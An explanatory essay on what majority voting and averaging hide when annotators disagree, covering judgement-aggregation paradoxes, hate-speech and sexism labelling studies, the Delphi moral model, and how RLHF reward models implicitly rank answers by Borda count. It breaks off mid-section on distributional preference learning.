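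*When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (He, 2026) compares majority voting with STAPLE in simulations. When the target filled 5% of the image, majority voting scored 0.84 for overlap with the true outline and STAPLE scored 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper recommends majority voting by default for up to ten experts, especially for small structures. But the simulations assumed a single true outline for each image, so the results don't show that voting works when several different outlines are reasonable.

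### Judgements with linked parts

Suppose a platform bans any post that both targets a protected group and contains a threat. Three annotators judge a post as follows.

| Annotator | Targets a protected group? | Contains a threat? | Breaks the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each annotator's answers can be consistent even when the majority's answers contradict one another. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts where several judges vote on linked questions, such as whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it.

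List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that a different voting rule can't solve the problem in general. They consider rules that meet three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every combination of complete and logically consistent individual judgements.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which annotator gave which set of judgements.
- **Systematicity:** the group's answer to each question depends only on the individual answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

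No such rule can guarantee that the group will answer every question, avoid contradictions and accept everything that follows from its answers. The theorem applies to any group of two or more people judging two independent claims, the claim that both are true, and the claim that they are not both true.

The post is enough to prove the theorem for three annotators. Anonymity and systematicity mean that whether the group accepts a claim depends only on the number of votes for it. The claims "it targets a protected group", "it contains a threat" and "it doesn't break the rule" have two votes each, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three would be contradictory. If the group rejects all three, it must accept that the post breaks the rule. This implies that the post targets a protected group and contains a threat, but the group has rejected both of those claims.

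A team can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the requirements. The most practical choice is often to give up systematicity and let some answers determine the others. The team could take majority votes on the two parts and conclude that the post breaks the rule, or vote only on whether the post breaks the rule and leave it up.

Voting on the parts can catch more breaches than voting on the conclusion, but it can also produce more false alarms. Suppose three annotators are each right 80% of the time about each part, independently. If a post breaks the rule, voting on the parts catches it 80% of the time, compared with 70% for voting on the conclusion. If a post targets a protected group but contains no threat, voting on the parts wrongly finds a breach 9% of the time, compared with 7%. A platform that worries more about missed threats than false alarms might therefore prefer to vote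 on the parts.

Voting on the parts can also produce a conclusion that everyone rejects. In an example from List and Pettit, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each condition gets two of the three votes, so voting on the conditions favours the sacrifice. But each employee doubts a different condition, so all three oppose it. People may also disagree about which questions should come first.

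Giving up anonymity means letting one person decide. That person's answers will be consistent if they reason well, but the other annotators' labels no longer count, so they can't correct that person's mistakes.

The team could also give up universal domain and rely on the annotators' disagreements to follow a pattern, perhaps after a discussion. In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, List (2002) proves that the majority's answers are consistent if the annotators can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of annotators, the majority always agrees with the person in the middle, whose own answers are consistent. No ordering of A, B and C meets this condition, and the team can't guarantee that one will after a discussion.

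Finally, the team could leave some questions unanswered. With *k* questions, accepting an answer only if it gets more than (k − 1)/k of the votes prevents contradictions. For the post's three questions, that threshold is two-thirds. No answer gets more than that, so all three questions would remain open, and the platform would still have to decide whether to remove the post.

### The average airman

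An average can match nobody in a group even when each measurement clusters around its mean. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, looked for average men among 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel. He chose ten measurements useful for designing clothes, and expected that cockpit measurements would have given much the same result. A man counted as approximately average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. Daniels first removed everyone who was not average on the first measurement, then everyone left who was not average on the second, and so on.

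| Measurement added | Men still average on every measurement |
|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 |
| Sleeve length | 143 |
| Crotch height | 73 |
| Torso circumference | 28 |
| Hip circumference | 12 |
| Neck circumference | 6 |
| Waist circumference | 3 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 |
| Crotch length | 0 |

The final zero is less surprising than it looks, because between 24% and 42% of the men were in the average range on any one measurement. If the measurements were unrelated, we could multiply the ten shares and would expect 0.01 men to be average on all of them. But body measurements are related, since tall men tend to have long arms, which helps explain why two men passed the first nine tests when we would otherwise expect 0.05.

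The result also depends on how narrowly Daniels defined "average". If he had accepted anyone within one standard deviation of the mean, about 90 men would have passed all ten tests, even if the measurements were unrelated and followed bell curves. Still, when a team averages annotators' answers to many separate questions, the resulting profile may not match a typical annotator, or any annotator.

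Daniels advised designers to plan for a range of people. A doorway only as high as the average man would make about half the men stoop, while 95% of them could walk upright through one 6 feet 1 inch high. For designs that depended on several measurements, his laboratory offered to work out the requirements case by case, because there were too many combinations to publish.

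## What is lost when annotators disagree about values?

The drivers who steered around the tree on different sides had the same goal, so a car that copied either group would have satisfied everyone. People who disagree about values want different outcomes. If annotators disagree about whether a comment that mocks a religious practice is harmful, the platform must still remove it or leave it up, and some annotators will think it chose wrongly.

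Annotators labelling hate speech often disagree about values. Their answers depend partly on what they count as an attack and how much offence they think people should tolerate. Taking the majority label settles those questions without anyone discussing them.

### How a vote can overrule the people a comment attacks

Suppose one in ten annotators in a pool belongs to the group that a comment attacks, and the team picks five annotators at random. The chance that none of the five belongs to the group is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance that three or more do, which would give the group a majority, is less than 1%.

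Suppose also that everyone in the group finds the comment hateful, and so do 30% of the other annotators. A random annotator then has a 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 37% chance of calling it hateful, and a majority of five annotators will call it hateful 27% of the time. With 101 annotators, the chance of a hateful majority falls below 1%. Recruiting annotators in exact proportion to the population wouldn't help, because the group is a minority in the population too.

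Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, give two reasons to pay special attention to the group a comment targets. Its members suffer most of the harm, and they usually have the most relevant experience of it. If the other annotators merely lack knowledge, a team could explain the comment to them and ask again, but the targeted group would still bear most of the harm even if everyone understood the comment equally well.

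A majority can also label harmless posts as offensive. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study in which less experienced annotators labelled more posts as hate speech than experienced ones did. In another, annotators were less likely to find text in African-American English offensive if researchers told them that it was in that dialect or that its author was probably Black. A vote among people who don't know a community can therefore leave up abuse against its members and remove their harmless posts.

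### Predicting what the targeted group would say

Fleisig and colleagues built a model to estimate the targeted group's view, using RoBERTa and GPT-2, two language models that are small by current standards. They used a dataset in which five annotators had rated each comment from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive) and had answered questions about themselves. The model works in three steps:

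1. It guesses which groups the comment targets.
2. It finds the annotators who belong to those groups.
3. It predicts each of their ratings from the comment and a short description of the annotator, which covers details such as age, race, politics and experience of abuse online.

The part that predicts ratings is trained with squared error, so it still learns averages. But because it has information about each annotator, it can learn the average for similar people instead of the average for everyone. The table below compares its mean absolute error with that of a model given only the text.

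| Prediction | Text only | With annotator information | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator's rating | 0.88 | 0.69 | 22% |
| Variance among a comment's annotators | 1.16 | 0.78 | 33% |
| Average rating from the targeted group | 0.76 | 0.59 | 22% |

The model was less reliable at predicting which groups a comment targeted. On 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, its predictions were exactly right for 58 and at least partially right for 81.

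No single fact about an annotator improved the predictions much. Adding only the annotator's race to the text left the error at 0.88, and adding only whether they considered toxic posts a problem reduced it to 0.87. Adding both facts and the annotator's social media use reduced it to 0.79. Group membership is therefore only a rough guide to someone's opinion, and a model that predicts "the group's view" can hide disagreement within the group, just as a vote hides it in the whole pool. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using the predictions to find comments that members of the group should judge themselves, and warn against using the predictions to replace those people.

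### Hateful or merely offensive?

People who agree that a post is objectionable may still disagree about how bad it is. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts and on 950 of the test posts. On 405 of those 950 (42.6%), the disagreement was only between "hateful" and "offensive".

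The researchers take this as evidence that annotators disagree mostly about whether a post is hateful or offensive. Such disagreement is common, but on the other 57% of disputed posts, at least one annotator saw nothing objectionable. Their statistical test shows something different, that annotators disagreed more about posts with an offensive label (67.9%) than about hateful (50.5%) or normal ones (35.5%).

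Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three versions of BERT, an older language model. One learned from majority labels and one from soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged these outputs to give its answer.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
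| Accuracy on disputed posts labelled "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Confidence when wrong about hateful or offensive | 71% | 65% | 50% |

Neither alternative closed the gap between agreed and disputed posts, and the version with separate outputs widened it. That version did become less confident about its mistakes, which could help a moderator decide which posts to check. But it averaged its outputs at the last step, which merged the annotators again. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge this and say that better ways of using individual annotators' predictions might help more.

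### What does accuracy mean on a disputed post?

An accuracy of 58% on disputed posts may be better than it sounds, because the label counted as correct is one that at least one of the three annotators rejected. Three other annotators might have chosen a different label.

We can work out how much this matters for posts on which everyone chooses either "hateful" or "offensive". Suppose a share *p* of a large pool would call a certain kind of post hateful, and the team picks three annotators at random. The chance of a 2–1 vote for "hateful" is 3p²(1 − p), and the chance of a 2–1 vote for "offensive" is 3p(1 − p)². Among the posts with a 2–1 vote, the share with a "hateful" majority is

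3p²(1 − p) / [3p²(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)²] = p

If 58% of the pool would call these posts hateful, a model that always answers "hateful" will match the majority on 58% of the disputed posts. It can't do better without information about which annotators the team picked. The 58% in the experiment could therefore come from a bad model or from one that is nearly as good as possible, and we can't tell which from the accuracy score.

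The gap between agreed and disputed posts also results partly from majority voting itself. Annotators always match the unanimous labels they helped produce, but on 2–1 votes they match the majority two-thirds of the time on average, a gap of 33 percentage points. The models trained on majority and soft labels had gaps of 22 and 23 points, respectively. No training method should be expected to eliminate such a gap, so a remaining gap isn't good evidence that a method ignores minority views.

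Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that teams should change how they collect labels. They suggest, among other things, replacing the two categories with a scale of harm, perhaps from 1 to 5. A scale would show how far apart annotators are, but a team that averaged the scores could still give a comment 2.6 when nobody had chosen a score close to that.

### Sexism in three Arabic dialects

When the same few people label a whole dataset, it is easier to see whether they disagree consistently. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in that dialect were sexist towards women. They disagreed on 34.1% of the comments.

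Carelessness probably explains little of the disagreement. The annotators gave the expected answer to at least 95% of the clear-cut comments that the researchers hid among the others. When they saw a comment again in a later batch, they repeated their earlier answer 93% of the time. Yet one Moroccan annotator called 33% of the comments sexist and another called 55% sexist. These two seem to have had different standards, though answers to clear-cut comments can't show how carefully someone judges borderline ones.

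Each panel had two men and one woman, so the men could outvote the woman on whether a comment about women was sexist.

The researchers compared GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, with two smaller Arabic models they had trained on the majority labels. All three were wrong on 30% to 45% of the disputed comments and 9% to 23% of the unanimous ones. On a common measure where 1 is perfect, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.80 on the combined test set and the better of the smaller models scored 0.77.

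The models scored similarly but made opposite mistakes. Between 71% and 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were comments it called sexist but most annotators didn't. The smaller models more often missed sexism without an obvious insult, such as the claim that a wife's duty is to obey and raise children. They missed 12% to 26% of the comments that all three annotators called sexist, while GPT-5.6 Terra missed 3% to 11%.

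Choosing a model can therefore mean favouring some annotators' judgements over others'. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed 83% to 85% of the time with the two Moroccan annotators who saw more sexism, but only 73% of the time with the third. The smaller models agreed with all three about equally often. Of the 19 derogatory generalisations about women that the majority labelled not sexist and at least one model misclassified, 14 had one annotator who called the comment sexist. A model that agreed with that annotator was marked wrong.

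Training the smaller models on soft labels mostly brought their predictions closer to the annotators' labels on disputed comments, but moved them further away on unanimous ones. The models became less certain in general and still couldn't reliably predict which comments people would dispute.

Many of GPT-5.6 Terra's apparent errors involved religious advice. In one comment, the writer tells another woman that wearing the hijab is a duty for Muslim women like them, not a choice. All three annotators labelled the comment not sexist, but GPT-5.6 Terra labelled it sexist, even though its instructions included the annotators' definition of sexism. Bazaid and Zubiaga say they can't tell from their data whether the model is biased against religious content or simply interprets gender norms differently. Asking what "women" think wouldn't settle whether the comment is sexist, because some women give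 this advice and others object to it.

### Delphi, a model of everyday morality

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt by researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and York University to predict moral judgements in general. Their language model, Delphi, takes a short description of an everyday situation and outputs a moral judgement. It rated helping a friend as good, but helping a friend spread fake news as bad.

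Delphi learned from 1.7 million examples, which the researchers compiled from existing datasets. Most came from Social Chemistry, in which crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb about situations from sources such as an advice column and a Reddit forum. The researchers rephrased these rules in many ways. They also reversed them, turning "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and trained Delphi to reject the reversed version. This turned 292,000 rules of thumb into about 1.4 million examples, so people made far fewer than 1.7 million separate judgements. One of the other datasets deliberately left out divisive subjects such as capital punishment.

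Delphi gave the right answer to 92.8% of new examples, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose model of the time, which was given no examples to copy. Delphi's accuracy fell to 80.4% when it had to distinguish good, bad and optional actions. An answer counted as right if it matched what crowdworkers think, which is also what training had rewarded. To check Delphi's written answers, the researchers asked three crowdworkers whether each was plausible and took the majority vote.

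The researchers put Delphi online in October 2021, and the public sent it more than four million questions. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers from it, and a disclaimer appeared on the website within days.

### From prediction to verdict

A general critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics*, followed in November 2021. The published version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), objects to the whole project and not only to Delphi's mistakes. Delphi's creators had called it a descriptive model, meaning that it reports what people believe. But a survey describes beliefs by stating what share of people hold them, while Delphi just labels an action wrong. The critics argue that this turns a prediction about opinion into a moral verdict and treats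 the average view as the correct one.

They use the guesses about the ox to explain why that is a mistake. The ox had one weight, which anyone could check with a scale, but nobody can check a moral judgement that way. The majority may also be prejudiced. Talat and colleagues point out that in some parts of Europe most people hold hostile views of Roma, and that a model trained on their judgements could adopt those views. Hiring more annotators from the same population would only make the model reproduce the prejudice more accurately.

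These majorities can be wrong even though morality has no measurable answer, if people can have better or worse reasons for their moral views. A vote leaves those reasons out. Talat and colleagues think that societies revise their moral views through debate, as they did over slavery, and that a model like Delphi gives people no arguments to challenge and no one to hold responsible.

The critics go further and claim that any model that produces moral judgements sets norms. That seems too strong if the model only predicts that most of the crowdworkers in its data would disapprove. But however the prediction is worded, the crowd's typical opinion becomes a rule when other software acts on it. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to select the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories, and other researchers used it to steer characters in text-based games.

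Four years later, Delphi's creators published a fuller defence, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). They say Delphi predicts the judgements of a particular group, mostly educated white Americans, and isn't ready to be an authority on how to behave. They still defend learning from examples, because researchers who start from general principles have to choose those principles, which leaves more room for their own values.

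The Delphi researchers also accept that a crowd's judgements need correcting. The philosopher John Rawls argued that moral theory should "work from both ends", using judgements about cases to revise principles and principles to revise judgements. Delphi supplies only the judgements, so the researchers tried two ways of adding principles.

In the first test, Delphi judged 8,094 statements, each saying that a certain group had a certain human right. It rejected 1.3% of them overall, and 6.1% of those about groups such as poor, homeless or rich people. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" reduced the overall rejection rate to 0.2%, so Delphi may often have been describing the world as it is. Training on extra crowd judgements, many of them about questions of identity, reduced the overall rate to 0.7% for the original wording and 0.1% for the "should" wording.

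The researchers also built a hybrid that combines Delphi's predictions with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including rules against killing and deceiving. The hybrid discards some judgements to reduce contradictions between them. Its accuracy rose by 3.7% on difficult questions from the public and fell by 2.0% on the original kind of example.

These corrections needed a standard outside the crowd. To count an answer as biased, the researchers had to assume that every group has every right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whatever annotators might think. For the hybrid, somebody had to choose Gert's rules and decide how much weight to give them, and the researchers say that using the rules doesn't mean they endorse them. The hybrid then takes a majority vote among the remaining judgements. Even its score on the difficult questions depended on the majority vote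 of five annotators, so it would have scored lower for rightly overruling a prejudiced majority.

### Are the dissenters careless or prejudiced?

The case for protecting minority labels depends partly on how many of them are mistakes. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, examined 100 disputed posts from each of two English datasets about sexism. An expert judged that a reasonable argument could support the minority label in 69% of the disagreements in one dataset and 76% in the other. The other minority labels seemed to be careless or mistaken.

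Some of the defensible labels had little to do with values. In the second dataset, annotators had to choose one kind of sexism for each post, and most of the valid disagreements arose because more than one kind fitted.

Deciding what counts as a mistake can also require a moral judgement. For the post "Ugly women don't count", two annotators chose different kinds of sexism and a third said it wasn't sexist. The researchers treated the third label as noise. Most people would probably agree, but if the annotator read the post carefully and saw nothing wrong with it, the researchers rejected a sincere opinion.

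The crowdworkers who labelled HateXplain also highlighted the words that influenced them, which gives another way to check for carelessness. When two annotators disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, the words they highlighted overlapped substantially 73% of the time, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This suggests they read the post and judged it differently. But a careless reader can also spot an obvious slur, and Muhumuza and colleagues admit that three annotators per post are too few to distinguish different standards from error.

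Always using the minority's label would create new problems. When Pandya and colleagues replaced the majority label with the least common one, the share of posts labelled sexist in one dataset rose only from 31% to 34%. But a model trained on the new labels classified 49% of posts as sexist, compared with 28% for the same kind of model trained on majority labels.

Careful dissenters may still be prejudiced. Suppose ten annotators judge two comments about Roma. The first repeats a stereotype, and only the two Roma annotators call it harmful. The second is a plain insult, and everyone calls it harmful except two annotators who dislike Roma. Both votes are 8–2, and all ten annotators would give the same answers if asked again. Many people would side with the minority on the first comment and the majority on the second. Because the votes are split identically, they would have to look at what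 the comments say and why people object.

### Whose judgement should count?

Suppose one member of the targeted group gives a comment a 5 for harm and four other annotators give it a 1. If everyone counts equally, the average is 1.8. If the group and the other annotators each get half the weight, it is 3. If only the group counts, it is 5.

Squared error can accommodate any of these choices. With a weight wᵢ for each annotator, the loss and the best prediction are

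L(c) = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − c)²

c = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Training can find *c* once somebody has set the weights, but minimising this loss can't determine what the weights should be. If training could change them too, it could reduce the loss to zero by giving all the weight to any one annotator. Measuring accuracy can't determine the weights either, because someone must first decide whose labels count as correct.

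A team can use statistics to narrow the disagreement by looking for careless answers and gaps in knowledge, and by measuring how many posts each choice of weights would remove. If careful, informed people still disagree, the team has to justify its choice of weights on other grounds.

Giving the targeted group the final say is attractive because its members bear most of the harm, but the rule is hard to apply. Members disagree, for example about religious advice on dress. Fleisig and colleagues note that some comments set two groups against each other, such as by saying that members of one group hurt the other, and both groups may then be considered the target. The writer can also be harmed, particularly if they belong to the group and the platform removes their post because outsiders misunderstood it.

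Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators from the communities that posts attack, but point out that repeated exposure to slurs and threats is harmful. They say teams should at least pay these annotators properly, warn them about the content, let them choose whether to take part and offer mental-health support.

The right rule also depends on what the label is for. Pandya and colleagues contrast a live stream with zero tolerance for sexism with a large social network that might remove a post only if most users would object. A platform could send a post to a moderator whenever one member of the targeted group objects, but require much stronger agreement before banning the writer. Whoever sets those thresholds is making a moral decision, and should be willing to explain it to the people it affects and hear their appeals.

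## What happens when pooled preferences train a chatbot?

A team that averages harm scores can see that it has to decide whose scores count. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the formula used to train the reward model on people's choices determines whose choices count, and developers may not notice.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models turn choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, then

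P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being the annotator's choice. A gap of 1 gives the better answer 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The loss for each comparison is −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If there are only two answers and 60% of annotators choose A, the loss is lowest when the gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, because the model then predicts 60%.

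The formula assumes that all annotators have the same scores in mind and sometimes choose the worse answer by chance. When people really disagree about three or more answers, there may be no set of scores that fits every comparison, so training can only find the closest fit.

### A voting rule nobody chose

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. The table below shows how many people prefer each colour to each of the others.

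| | Over red | Over blue | Over green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

The total is called the Borda count. Red wins, although three of the five people prefer blue to everything else.

A reward model would also put red first. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count if it is trained on unlimited comparisons that cover all pairs equally often and it can give each answer any score.

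Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the lowest loss, a small change in the score of any answer *y* makes no difference. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y beats z)

where both sums run over all the answers *z*, and comparing *y* with itself counts as half a win on each side. The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for *y*, and the right side is the number it actually gets, which is its Borda count. The left side rises whenever r(y) rises, and it is the same function of r(y) for every answer. An answer with more wins must therefore have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

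For the colours, the best scores are 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. These scores imply that 58% of people prefer red to blue and 82% prefer red to green, but the true figures are 40% and 100%. The scores still satisfy the equation because it only requires red's total to be correct, and the two errors cancel in that total.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who understand the rule can exploit it. If the three people who like blue best pretended to like red least, blue would get 6 points, green 5 and red 4.

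The theorem describes an ideal case, because a real reward model has to score every answer with the same parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* shows that Bradley–Terry learning can then break basic rules of voting. Halpern and colleagues explain one such failure, in which a model with a limited set of features gives the lower score to an answer that every annotator prefers. The model has to fit all the comparisons at once, and the unanimous comparison may have little influence on the fit.

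### Safe answers and near-copies

The Borda count, which gives an answer one point each time someone ranks it above another answer, tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Suppose 100 people rank three answers about whether zoos should exist. One defends zoos, one condemns them, and one sets out both sides. Fifty-five people rank the defence first and the condemnation last, 45 rank them the other way round, and everyone puts the balanced answer second. The defence wins with 110 points to the balanced answer's 100. If the chatbot also produces a clumsier paraphrase of the balanced answer, which everyone ranks just below the original, the balanced answer wins with 200 points to the defence's 165.

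| Answer | Borda count with three answers | With the paraphrase added |
|---|---|---|
| Defends zoos | 110 | 165 |
| Condemns zoos | 90 | 135 |
| Sets out both sides | 100 | 200 |
| Paraphrase of the balanced answer | – | 100 |

The balanced answer moves from second place to first, although nobody has changed their mind, because it beats its own paraphrase 100 times, while the defence of zoos beats the paraphrase only 55 times.

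*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) suggests that this rule could help explain why chatbots can feel like "the safe average", even without deliberate safety training. The example also shows that a compromise may win because of which other answers happen to be in the data. This dependence matters more for chatbots than for elections because language models produce many paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a version of the loss that gives less weight to large groups of similar answers, but someone still has to define when two answers are similar.

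The strategy with the highest total benefit can lose a Borda count. In an example from *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025), three strategies compete on three tasks. One has the highest total benefit and comes second on every task, which gives it 3 Borda points. Another gets 4 points by coming first twice and last once.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before they train the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win. Blue then beats red because it wins both of its head-to-head votes. The defence of zoos also wins, whether or not the paraphrase is included. Copeland's rule ignores the size of each majority, so a 51–49 win counts as much as a unanimous one.

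Often only one annotator labels each pair. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) shows that a reward model can then give the highest score to an answer that beats every other answer in the data, if there is one, and offers this as a reason RLHF works well in practice. But a single annotator may disagree with the majority. If a different randomly chosen person labelled each pair of colours, blue would win both its contests only 36% of the time.

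### The student-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American high-school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most users come from richer families and would rather read about something else.

Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 20 units. The mean benefit is

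0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2

But 80% of users prefer the answer without the grant information, so the reward model scores that answer ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 higher. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out. Taking a majority vote first would lead to the same decision.

The mean does better than the vote here. If users had reported their benefit in units and the company had trained a model on those reports with squared error, it would have learned the mean, +3.2, and favoured including the information. But the comparisons don't show how much the grant matters to anyone, and would look the same whether the poorer students gained 2 units or 2,000. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always use such comparisons to rank answers by mean benefit, even with unlimited data.

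Income is "hidden context" in this example because it affects people's choices but the reward model never receives it. Hidden context does no harm to the ranking if it acts like ordinary noise, meaning that people's departures from the mean are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. The Borda count and the mean then put the answers in the same order. That condition fails here because people differ much more about the answer that mentions the grant.

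Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous too, because it could mean catering to whoever has the most extreme ones. In this case, a chatbot that knew each student's income could avoid the trade-off by telling only those who might qualify.

### How optimisation magnifies a split

When developers train the chatbot against the reward model, they add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Let *b* be the strength of optimisation, which is one divided by the weight of the penalty. In theory, the best chatbot gives each answer a probability proportional to

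starting probability × e^(b × score)

If the scores of two answers fit a 60–40 split among annotators, then

new odds = starting odds × (0.6 / 0.4)^b

With equal starting odds and b = 10, the new odds are 1.5¹⁰ = 57.7 to 1, so the favoured answer appears 98% of the time. The table below shows how often it appears for other splits and strengths.

| Split among annotators | b = 1 | b = 10 | b = 100 |
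|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80–20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that typical settings correspond to values of *b* between 10 and 100. The same formula applies to direct preference optimisation, a common shortcut that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Real training may stop well short of the theoretical optimum, but the calculation suggests one reason chatbots' answers may be less varied than people's.

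The result also depends on the starting model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes "preference collapse", in which a minority opinion disappears because the starting model was already extremely lopsided. Suppose the starting model gives one answer 99% of the time and 60% of people prefer the other. At b = 1, the majority's answer would appear only 1.5% of the time. A weaker setting therefore doesn't guarantee a chatbot that reflects people's preferences.

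Like a majority vote, magnifying a split is useful if the minority labels are mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that annotators disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset they used, and that much of this disagreement may be random noise.

They propose a method called soft preference learning for cases where the variety is worth keeping. The ordinary penalty keeps the chatbot close to the starting model and also keeps its answers varied. Their method weights these two effects separately, so developers can increase variety without tying the chatbot more closely to the starting model. One setting makes the answers follow the annotators' split, adjusted for the starting model. Quality began to fall as they approached that setting, and a value between it and the standard one worked best.

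### Why people choose different answers

Much of the disagreement about chatbot answers has little to do with moral values. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. The published version of HelpSteer2 excluded the pairs with the most disagreement, so the researchers restored them.

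They read samples of the disputed pairs and identified ten causes of disagreement. The table below gives the most common ones. More than one cause can apply to a pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
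| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |

Deciding on the cause also took judgement. When three of the researchers classified the same pairs, they agreed only moderately, scoring just under 0.6 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Many of these disagreements are easy to resolve. Someone who wants a short answer can ask for one, and a chatbot can ask what an unclear request means. But a reward model that gives each answer a single score doesn't help the chatbot learn when to ask, because the scores don't show which pairs of answers people disagree about.

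Zhang and colleagues tested this by treating a small gap between two scores as a sign of disagreement. They measured how often this method ranked a strongly disputed pair as more divisive than a pair on which people agreed. The single-score models did so 40% to 49% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label didn't help.

Language models that judge other models' answers had the same problem. One judge picked a winner in 73% of the MultiPref pairs on which people agreed and in 76% of those on which they strongly disagreed. The researchers also looked at disputed prompts in WildBench, a test built from real users' requests. In six cases, the request was unclear and one chatbot asked the user to clarify it, and the judge marked that chatbot down in five. Developers who use such tests to choose between chatbots could therefore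 reject one for asking a sensible question.

### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' solution, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below *x*. A large *s* suggests that people judge the answer very differently. Another version predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores.

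The researchers tried both on a dataset from Anthropic, an AI company. In half of the comparisons, annotators had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. The training data didn't label which comparisons were which, but the bell-curve version's scores still showed the mixture. The answers explained 89% of the variation in its scores when it was trained only on the helpfulness data and 77% with only the harmlessness data, but just 53% with both.

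The next test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, the reward model scored a harmful answer and a safe one. The table below shows how often it gave the harmful answer the higher score, and how often its scores matched the annotators' choice of the more helpful of two ordinary answers.

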